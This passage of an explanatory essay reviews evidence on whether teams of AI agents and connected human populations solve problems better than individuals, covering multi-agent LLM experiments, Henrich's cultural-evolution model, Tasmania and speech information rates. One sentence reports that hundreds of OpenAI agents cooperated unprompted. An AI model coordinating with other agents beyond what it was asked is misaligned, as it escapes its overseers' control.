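| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in the grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because looking up the recipe was instant and all the agents could already see the inventory, but they still used part of their budget discussing these jobs.

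Most of the gain in finance came from searching in several directions at once. The independent teams, whose members never exchanged a message, did 57 per cent better than the single agent, which puts their success rate at about 55 per cent. Adding a coordinator raised it to 63 per cent. Parallel search therefore accounted for roughly 20 of the 28 percentage points gained, and communication for the other eight. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, using more than one agent changed performance by −0.3 per cent.

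The budgets may also have favoured the teams. Kim and colleagues aimed to match total computation, but their settings allowed a single agent ten steps per problem and the three workers in a centralised team up to 45 in total. Some of the teams' gain in finance could therefore reflect extra work. Their losses in planning are more striking because they occurred despite this allowance.

#### The 45 per cent ceiling

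Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. They describe this as their most robust result. A plausible explanation is that a capable agent leaves few mistakes for other agents to correct, while coordinating them takes just as much work. In a follow-up on web searches with newer models, GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and 48 per cent with its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36 to 50 per cent.

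The 45 per cent figure is less certain than the general pattern. It comes from a statistical term for how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's success, and that term is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for there being only six sets of tasks. A related term remains significant, but it shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. There are also exceptions on both sides of 45 per cent. Decentralised teams improved on the single agent's 62.9 per cent in office work, and centralised teams did considerably worse than its 34.4 per cent on the command line.

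#### Do teams multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These factors, estimated from records of the agents' work, measure the additional computation that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. A coordinator that checks results seems to help. Logical contradictions fell to 9.1 per cent in centralised teams, compared with 16.8 per cent in independent ones. But the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for efficiency and other features of the teams.

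### Coordination or just extra attempts?

A team of five agents that talks for two rounds calls its model about ten times, so if it beats a single call, the cause could be the conversation or the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates these explanations by comparing teams with independent attempts that use similar resources. The simplest such comparison is with the most common answer from several runs of one model.

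An experiment in Choi, Zhu and Li's *Debate or Vote* (2025) illustrates the difference. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time. A simple vote on five agents' opening answers, taken before any of them had read the others, was right 74.7 per cent of the time, and a debate among the five was right 71.5 per cent of the time. The additional attempts therefore raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and the debate then lowered it by 3.2 points while using more computation.

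This pattern was common in the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a stronger baseline, such as a vote. The team did not beat the stronger baseline in 53 of them. Across studies, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below baselines that had repeated attempts or a matched budget. Teams did worse than these baselines on average in eight studies and better in one.

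A simple model in *PACE* explains how discussion can reduce accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a chance $u$ of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a chance $v$ of switching to a wrong one. The share of agents who are right then moves towards

$$p^* = \frac{u}{u+v}.$$

With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.2$, the share of agents who are right moves towards 60 per cent. If 40 per cent start out right, one round of discussion raises this to 50 per cent. If 70 per cent start out right, it falls to 65 per cent. Discussion therefore helps groups that start below 60 per cent and harms those that start above it, which fits the finding that teams help less as the single agent improves. The model assumes that the chance of switching does not depend on how many colleagues are right, which is probably too simple, but it shows that discussion can make a good group worse without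 any unusual failure.

#### When members know different things

*PACE* also proves that if every agent has received the same information, messages between them cannot add evidence about the answer. Messages can still help an agent with limited computation reason better, but so can more thinking or more attempts.

Connecting one more agent can sometimes add a great deal at once. Suppose three agents each see one coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. One agent alone, or two who compare coins, can only guess. When the third reports its coin, their accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent. This is a real threshold in communication, but a piece of evidence usually makes one answer only a little more likely.

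Agents can also fail to combine what they know even when they can exchange it, much as Stasser and Titus's students did. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) a version of the hidden-profile task, splitting the evidence among several agents. Their discussion beat a pool of separate attempts that had a smaller budget, but it did worse than a placebo condition, in which the content of the messages did not match the problem, and worse than guessing among the four options.

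#### A planner and a critic that changed nothing

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, tested a popular way of dividing work among AI agents, in which a planner sets goals, an executor acts and a critic suggests corrections. All three used the same model, with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They used an automatic search to improve the written instructions for the team and another to improve those for a single agent, with the same number of model calls allowed for each search.

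On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the single agent succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time and the team 76.9 per cent, a difference well within chance. The team used 32.2 calls per task in the final test, compared with 18.0 for the single agent. On a simulated shopping task the team scored lower, 0.185 against 0.245, though this difference could also have been chance. During the household tasks the critic intervened 163 times but never changed the executor's decision. The automatic search ended with blank instructions for both the planner and the critic.

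The experiment shows that roles alone do not create useful specialisation. All three members had the same abilities and little reason to disagree. A larger model might criticise its own work better, and a critic trained for the job or given a different tool might notice things that the executor missed, but Dylan and colleagues tested neither possibility.

### How performance changes with team size

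Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, increased the number of agents from one to eight. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and the first agent then gave the final answer. With small versions of the Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models (8 and 7 billion parameters), performance only fell as the team grew. With large versions (70 and 72 billion), it often rose at first and then declined.

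Longer conversations might confuse a model simply because it has more to read, so in one version Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length. The large Qwen model's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. In some philosophy conversations, groups of four or five got sidetracked amid apologies, praise and unusual interpretations from a minority of members.

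The evidence for an exact peak is weak. Each team answered only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the drop in algebra from four to eight agents amounts to four answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also apply the inverted U only to systems in which at least two team sizes equal or beat a single agent, a condition that partly builds in the initial rise. The broader claim that adding agents eventually stops helping has better support. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size in decentralised teams.

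They also found that the number of turns the agents took grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72, close to the square that Brooks's count of pairs would suggest. By extrapolation, ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. With a fixed computation budget, each agent would have very little left for its own reasoning.

#### The Ringelmann scaling law

Around a century ago the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling together exert less force than the sum of what each can pull alone. In his figures, a group of eight managed only about half its potential. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use his name for a related loss in AI teams. They start from the effective group size of a team with correlated answers and let the correlation change with the number of agents $N$, as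 $cN^{-\beta}$. The share of the team that counts as independent is then

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{1}{1 + c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the correlation is $c$ and effective size has the usual ceiling of $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between zero and one, effective size keeps growing, but at a slowing rate. It grows in proportion to team size only if $\beta$ is at least one.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 agents, mainly with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 agents who revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's had an effective size of about six. When the agents debated, their effective size was about 1.8. On multiple-choice questions, the ceiling on effective size was about 1.2, so 30 debating agents offered hardly more variety than one. Larger Qwen models had even lower ceilings. Other small models from the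 Llama and Ministral families followed the same pattern, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A successful team can have a low effective size. The main version of the measure used here tracks the variety of answers, so a team whose members all answer correctly has an effective size of one. Teams built from a Qwen3 model that was right 87 per cent of the time by itself naturally had little disagreement. It is more troubling that the agents also tended to be wrong together, and that debate made them no more accurate than reconsidering their own answers could.

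To show this, the researchers had some agents read a placebo, answers to unrelated problems, instead of their colleagues' answers to the current one. The variety of these agents' answers changed with team size in almost the same way as when agents simply reviewed their own work. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to between 26 and 28 per cent, and self-review produced a slightly larger gain (18.2 points) than debate (16.4). Most of the benefit therefore came from trying the problem again.

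Mixing models helped more than changing the conversation. Teams split equally among Qwen, Llama and Ministral had ceilings of about 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8 on the three tests, up from 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2. The estimated ceiling was higher but still did not rise with team size, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the result as an escape from the hard ceiling. Mixing models does not always help. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams that mixed stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger one.

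Newer models are better than all those tested in these experiments. The most recent results on team organisation come from brief checks with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the detailed measurements used earlier or much smaller models. Better models may coordinate more skilfully, but they can also do more alone, so a team adds less on tasks that one agent can already handle. The fairest test of a new model would therefore use problems that it usually fails alone and that people know how to divide.

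### Two million agents on Moltbook

All these teams were small, and their designers told the agents to cooperate. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write posts and reply to each other, had more than two million agents by early 2026. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether collective intelligence arises by itself in a very large population. They had their own agents post problems there and watched how the others responded.

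The hardest of the test's three tiers used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. Discussions on Moltbook reached the right answer 0.14 per cent of the time, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments. Even on the 35 questions that did receive comments, the discussions got three right, while GPT-5.2 got five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

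The second tier resembled an easy hidden profile. The researchers posted 103 school-level mathematics problems and had several agents add the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three problems received no outside response. The other ten received 12 attempted solutions, 11 of them correct. In the third tier, agents only had to continue a count by posting the next number. Of the 50 counting posts, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, only six of which continued the count correctly.

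Li and colleagues conclude that sparse and shallow interaction was the bottleneck. The second tier supports this well, because agents that did join in could usually find the facts and combine them. The first tier is less informative about ability, because the researchers asked the two individual models to answer every question, whereas agents on Moltbook didn't have to reply. People on a social network might also ignore most of two thousand difficult exam questions.

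To check whether the discussions also contained useful ideas that fell short of an answer, the researchers removed comments that gave an explicit answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. Most of these changes were only one to three answers out of 35, so they show no reliable benefit or harm.

Moltbook shows at least that large numbers of capable agents do not automatically form a more intelligent whole. Agents on the platform could contact each other, but few did, and discussions rarely went beyond a single round of replies. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated unprompted the month before.

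### Conversations inside one model

Some of the best evidence for collective reasoning comes from within single models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai and colleagues, January 2026) examined the text that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce while working through a problem. Self-posed questions with answers, changes of perspective and arguments between competing views appeared more often in this text than in the output of ordinary models. The researchers call this a society of thought, and two of them later argued more broadly, with the theorist Benjamin Bratton, that intelligence is social.

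They also tested whether these exchanges helped. When they strengthened an internal feature associated with surprise in conversation, a model's accuracy in an arithmetic game roughly doubled. In another experiment, small models rewarded only for correct answers began to use more conversational reasoning, and models first trained on dialogues learned faster. These results are stronger evidence than the transcripts alone, because a reader of the transcripts might see separate characters where there is only one model checking its work.

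The findings support the value of disagreement, but they do not show that several agents will beat one. The voices are all within one model and share the same memory and the whole discussion, so no time is lost summarising findings or waiting for replies. If a single model can produce useful disagreement internally, a team of its copies has even less to add, which may help explain why outside critics contribute so little in some experiments.

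### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Agents normally communicate in words, so each must compress a large internal calculation into a short message. Kim and colleagues suggest that sharing these calculations directly might avoid some of the coordination overhead they measured. Two methods already do this with small open-weight models.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) lets one language model use another's cache, the intermediate results a model stores as it reads so that it does not have to process the same text again. The researchers trained a separate network to translate one model's cache into a form the other could use. The receiving model was about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than when the two models exchanged text, and it responded about twice as fast.

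In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Yang and colleagues introduced LatentMAS, in which agents reason in internal states and pass these to each other without writing them out. The method needs no extra training. Across nine tests, it was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, produced at least 70 per cent less text and ran about four times as fast.

These experiments show that greater link capacity can improve a team. So far it has saved more time and text than it has added accuracy, and the results show no sign of a threshold beyond which performance rises suddenly. More efficient communication would still be very useful, because it would let more agents work together before coordination uses up their budget. It would not remove the errors that copies of one model share, or make a sequential task divisible.

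The methods also require a way to read another mind's internal states. Cache-to-Cache needs a learned translation between two models, and LatentMAS is simplest when the agents are copies of one model with the same internal format. Passing the complete working state between copies comes close to letting a single model continue its own thinking under a new instruction.

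## Accumulating knowledge across a population: did connection cause the human leap?

People can solve problems over many generations, with each generation learning what earlier ones worked out and adding a little. This takes far longer than the minutes or months that voters and teams of AI agents need. Some writers think this slow linking of minds caused the largest known rise in intelligence, the one that separated humans from other apes.

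In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new social unit of thinking, not from an upgrade to individual brains. They start with primates, whose intelligence they say grew with the size of their social groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let knowledge build up without anyone having to reconstruct all of it, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy later stored social knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe could run a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the wider economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the sequence through large societies of people and agents.

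These examples support the thesis unevenly. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and there is no sign that brains improved when it appeared, so records and institutions probably explain most of what followed. The primate example is much weaker. It rests on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. Group life may have caused that growth, but the growth enhanced individual brains. Language needs both a community of speakers and brains that can learn to speak, so it could be evidence for either connection or better individual brains.

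### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, describe a society and its social networks as a collective brain that produces know-how no member could produce alone. In their account, new ideas come from lucky accidents, from combining existing ideas and from small improvements. The rate of innovation depends on how many others people learn from, how accurately they copy, and how much their ideas differ. A later paper, *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, compares innovators to neurons because, on this view, an innovation doesn't depend on any particular person, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron.

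In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna drew the practical lesson that "to be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart." Whether he is right depends on how much an extra contact helps compared with a little extra ability. An earlier model by Henrich lets us calculate this.

### Henrich's model of copying

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagined $N$ people who practise a skill, such as making fishing nets, with varying success. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying usually loses something, so a learner's most likely result is $\alpha$ units below the teacher's level. In the model, results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Its spread depends on $\beta$, and a few learners surpass the teacher through luck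 or a good experiment.

In such a population the most skilled person is, on average, $\beta \ln N$ above the average person. Learners who copy that person end up $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ below them on average. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Take $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$. Among 1,000 people, the best is 6.91 units above the average, and the learners fall 6.42 units short of the best, so average skill rises by 0.49. Among 300 people, the best is only 5.70 units above the average. The learners fall just as far short as before, so average skill drops by 0.72. Growth and loss balance when

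$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577},$$

which here is about 616 people. Below that number the population gradually loses the skill, even though its members are exactly as able as those of a larger population.

If each person learns slightly better, so that copying loses 10 per cent less, the threshold falls from 616 people to about 306. It falls even more sharply for harder skills, as these values for $\beta = 1$ show.

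| Loss in copying, α | People needed | People needed after a 10% cut in α |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 51 |
| 7 | 616 | 306 |
| 10 | 12,400 | 4,500 |
| 14 | 675,000 | 167,000 |

A 10 per cent cut in copying loss has about the same effect as doubling the population when $\alpha$ is 7, and quadrupling it when $\alpha$ is 14. So on Henrich's own model, being social is not generally better than being smart, and the advantage of being smart is largest for the skills that are hardest to learn. Better brains can lower $\alpha$, but so can patient teaching and written instructions, which are both forms of linking.

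When the population crosses the threshold, a slow loss of skill becomes a slow gain. With $\alpha = 7$, a population of 600 loses 0.026 units of skill per generation and one of 650 gains 0.054. After ten generations the larger population is only 0.8 units ahead, less than the ordinary variation among learners. After a thousand generations, or roughly 25,000 years, it is 80 units ahead. Two populations that differ slightly in size can therefore end up with very different technology, though neither experiences a sudden gain. Henrich likewise describes the losses after a fall in population as fairly gradual, and expects them to stop once people settle on simpler techniques.

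Growth above the threshold would also slow in practice, because improved skills are usually harder to copy. $\alpha$ rises until the skill lost in copying equals the skill gained by choosing whom to copy, and the population's skill levels off. A larger population levels off at a higher skill, but each further rise takes many more people.

#### Whom people actually copy

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that people rarely copy the best person available. In their simulations, population size stopped mattering when everyone copied only a parent or only the most common behaviour. They cite several field studies in which members of small-scale societies learned mainly from their parents.

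Henrich had already considered the case where people copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise. The rate of change is then $p$ times as large, and the threshold is the same. If people copy the best person one time in ten, progress is ten times slower but requires no more people.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues add in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the field studies often show learning in two stages, with children picking up the basics from their parents and later adopting better techniques from others. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study reported that young men learned hunting from great elephant hunters. This is a good answer for skills such as hunting, where anyone can see who does well, but it is less convincing for skills whose results are hard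 to judge.

Henrich and colleagues report that the anthropologist Adrian Bell tested other parts of the model by observing women in Tonga learning a difficult weaving technique. He found that their results fitted a Gumbel distribution, and he estimated both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. His estimates suggested that a community could plausibly lose the skill if its teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

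### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait, 200 kilometres away, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. Henrich estimated that only about 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians were then learning any given skill from one another. If he is right, Tasmania is close to a natural experiment in which a population lost its links to other people without any change in its members' individual abilities.

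The archaeological record contains signs of decline. At the Rocky Cape site, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became finer over the same period, as the model suggests they would, because easier skills need fewer people. Even if these changes reflect a decline, the losses took several thousand years.

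Other archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. One suggested that grease and ochre on the skin protected people from the cold better than clothing did. Henrich responded by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is similar or harsher. People there hunted many of the same kinds of animals, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears, bone tools and sewn capes. Their population was at least twice as large, and they exchanged techniques with larger groups to the north. Climate alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Tasmanian toolkit, although the two places differed in many other ways.

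Vaesen and colleagues question whether Tasmanians lost much. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, whereas the model predicts that they would lose the harder skills and keep the easier ones.

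Henrich and colleagues reply that a tool should be considered together with the other tools and skills it was used with. Some of the lost bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing, and sewing a fitted cloak is harder than sharpening a bone. But clothing rarely survives in the ground, so its loss is an inference. Many of the other missing items may never have reached Tasmania. Isolation would still explain why Tasmanians lacked them, but the reason would be that they missed inventions made elsewhere, and the case would not show a population sinking below Henrich's threshold. Henrich and colleagues left a full answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on the case.

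### Larger populations and larger toolkits

Comparing many societies avoids relying on one disputed island. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of tool that ten island societies used to gather food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but between five and six times as many kinds of tool, which is the sort of slow, steady gain that a logarithm produces.

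*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* summarises a different objection from the anthropologist Dwight Read, that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies. Arctic hunters are an example. Henrich answers that $N$ counts everyone who learns from one another, including people in other groups. A band of a few dozen can therefore belong to a learning population of thousands.

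The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost important skills when those links broke. Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich recount in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the group's older and more knowledgeable members. The survivors didn't know how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They went without them for about forty years, then relearned the skills after Inuit from Baffin Island reached them in the 1860s. Contact with one other group gave the Polar Inuit a sudden gain, although the knowledge had long existed elsewhere.

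Broader tests have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as a risky environment. Two, including Kline and Boyd's, found evidence that population size mattered, and six did not. In four of those six, only environmental risk was related to complexity. Vaesen and colleagues also note that larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice. Neither of the two supporting studies accounted for this.

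Henrich and colleagues dispute the count. They say that three of the negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test. They also object that the negative studies counted the people in each society instead of measuring how many people shared information. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers assume that any small society with complex tools had outside contacts and that any large one with simple tools was poorly connected, no census could contradict the theory. They would need to measure contact separately, before looking at the tools.

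#### Did population growth start the human leap?

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) applied a version of Henrich's model to the Upper Palaeolithic transition, when elaborate tools, ornaments and art became much more common. They argued that denser populations and more migration allowed people to keep complex skills. This would explain why the transition happened at different times in different regions, without requiring any change in the brain.

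Vaesen and colleagues replied that newer genetic estimates put the African transition in a period of falling population, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and the European transition at a population low. Henrich and colleagues answered that these methods do not distinguish the size of a population from how divided it was. Migration between groups spreads skills but can make the population look smaller in the genetic record. If so, the newer estimates do not refute Powell's theory, but the older genetic estimates he and his colleagues used cannot strongly support it either.

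In their *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues said they had objected to using population size to explain the archaeological record, but had not rejected its importance altogether. Both sides could therefore agree that connection can help knowledge accumulate, though whether it set off the human leap remains open.

### Laboratory groups, and the cost of too much contact

Experiments can control how many people learn from each other. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) asked groups of two to 16 people to make virtual tools in a computer game. Everyone first saw how to make a simple tool that earned a small reward and a complex one that earned more. Members of smaller groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the complex tool and fall back on the simple one. Henrich and colleagues cite similar results from knot tying and other tasks, as well as one experiment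 that found no effect of group size. Participants could choose whom to copy and did not always choose the best person, so the experiments show that the mechanism works without Henrich's strictest assumption. But a session of an hour or two with a few students cannot show that the same mechanism transformed the human species.

More contact is not always better. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd had groups search for a treatment for an imaginary virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six and mixed six ingredients, and the best treatments required two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups, everyone could always see everyone's solutions, while in others people could see only their own subgroup's work. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016)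 reports that nobody in the fully connected groups found the most complex solutions, compared with 58 per cent under partial connection.

Copying a good solution makes sense for each person, but it can leave the whole group pursuing the same approach. If everyone copies the first discovery, nobody is left to make a different one. Partly separated subgroups are more likely to make different discoveries, though they need some contact to combine them. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, concluded that an intermediate amount of separation produces the most accumulation.

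Contact between isolated peoples is a more plausible route to a sudden gain than slow population growth. Suppose two isolated peoples each know ten techniques, with none in common. Each can try 45 pairs of techniques, or 90 between them. If they meet and share everything, 190 pairs become available, including 100 that neither could have tried before. Most will be useless, but a good one could appear soon after contact. ASU Now (2016) reports that such meetings may have produced "sudden leaps in cultural accumulation" in prehistory.

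The leap would use up differences in knowledge that had taken a long time to build. Once the two peoples know the same things, further contact between them does not produce another gain of that size. To repeat it, people who are already connected would have to find new outsiders or let some groups work apart for a while.

### Did brains change first?

All these studies involve people who are already good at learning from each other, so the studies cannot explain why chimpanzees, which also live in groups and copy one another to some extent, did not build up technology in the same way. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the obvious rival explanation is that individual minds improved first and accumulated culture followed.

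In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considered whether successive improvements to a mind bring smaller and smaller gains. Natural selection enlarged and reorganised the brains of human ancestors over a few million years, a short time for evolution, and humans became able to do things far beyond any chimpanzee. From this, Yudkowsky inferred that the gains from better brains had not been shrinking steeply along the way. If he is right, further improvements to a single mind could also bring large gains.

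His inference assumes that better brains produced most of the gap in ability. The economist Robin Hanson had put more weight on shared knowledge when the two debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. In Hanson's history of growth, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry. Human brain size changed little during the transitions to farming and industry, so brain growth cannot explain them. We cannot tell from the doubling times whether brains or culture drove the earlier change from ape to human, because both were developing then.

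Comparisons with living apes bear on that earlier change. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests measured understanding of the physical world, with tasks such as finding a hidden reward, judging quantities or using a tool. Others measured social skills, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

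| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children did about twice as well on the social ones. This counts against the simplest brains-first account, in which a more powerful general intelligence makes humans better at everything from the start. It fits the idea that humans became unusually good at learning from others and gained much of their later ability that way.

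The experiment leaves several possibilities open. A two-year-old's brain is still developing, while many of the apes were adults, so general differences in ability could appear later in childhood. The experimenters were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. The children had also spent more than two years among people, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people acquire even skills such as imitation largely through culture. Testing adults who had grown up without any culture would separate these effects, but raising people that way would be unethical.

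Adult chimpanzees can also do very well on some narrow tasks. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, describes a trained chimpanzee that was often better than people at recalling the order of ten briefly displayed digits. Practice may explain some of that advantage. Across species, though, individual cleverness is hard to separate from skill at social learning. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins*, reviews evidence that birds and primates with larger relevant brain areas tend to innovate more, use more tools and learn more from one another.

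Better brains and better connections may therefore have driven each other. According to *Animal and human innovation*, Muthukrishna and Henrich partly attribute the human brain's unusual size to this feedback. The more useful knowledge an animal has around it, the more it gains from being able to learn, so natural selection favours better learners, who then preserve more knowledge for the next generation.

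Under Henrich's equation, a small change in individuals could have had a large effect. Suppose a skill needed a population of 616 to maintain it, and the population was only 500. If a modest improvement in memory or attention reduced copying loss by 10 per cent, the threshold would fall to 306, and the same 500 people would begin to accumulate skill instead of losing it. Although the improvement would be in individuals, most of the eventual gain would come from the knowledge that the connected population built up afterwards.

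Yudkowsky considered whether human evolution included one-time gains of this sort, such as from the arrival of language. A species can go from accumulating almost no knowledge to accumulating a great deal only once. Humans today already have language, writing and a connected population of billions, so a new kind of link or a better brain would not start from the position our early ancestors were in.

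## Connecting brains directly: link capacity, experiments and the translation problem

Speech, writing and the internet all pass through the senses. One person turns a thought into words or pictures, and another hears or sees them. A direct link would skip both steps. Electrodes or sensors on the scalp would read activity in one brain, a computer would process it, and electrodes or magnetic pulses would stimulate the other brain. The link would rely on brain–computer interfaces, which are devices that read from or write to a brain. Engineers build most of these devices for people who are paralysed or blind, but some hope the same technology will let healthy people share thoughts much faster than they can talk. Whether that would make them better at solving problems depends on how much the speed of talking limits them now.

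### How much information speech carries

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits a second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre CNRS, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. People speak languages with more information per syllable more slowly, so the rates are nearly the same. Reaching 39 bits a second takes nearly eight syllables at 5 bits each, but only about five at 8 bits each.

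In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that this figure is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. A reader can usually guess the next letter of an English sentence, so each letter adds only about one bit. At 160 words a minute and five letters a word, a clear speaker conveys about 13 bits a second. Zheng and Meister made similar estimates for many other activities.

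| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (record holder) | 4.9 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record holder) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These estimates count only differences that matter to the task, so hitting a different key counts but hitting the same key slightly harder does not. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so a player who takes in the whole arrangement acquires 65 bits. The record holder did this in 5.5 seconds. He then solved the cube blindfolded in a little over seven seconds, so slow hands do not seem to have been the main limit.

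Zheng and Meister conclude that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second, although the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The table shows that "about 10" covers a range from 5 to 50, but even 50 is tiny compared with what the senses take in. Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thought that people communicate with computers too slowly through their fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second through an implant, and that a telephone would work as well.

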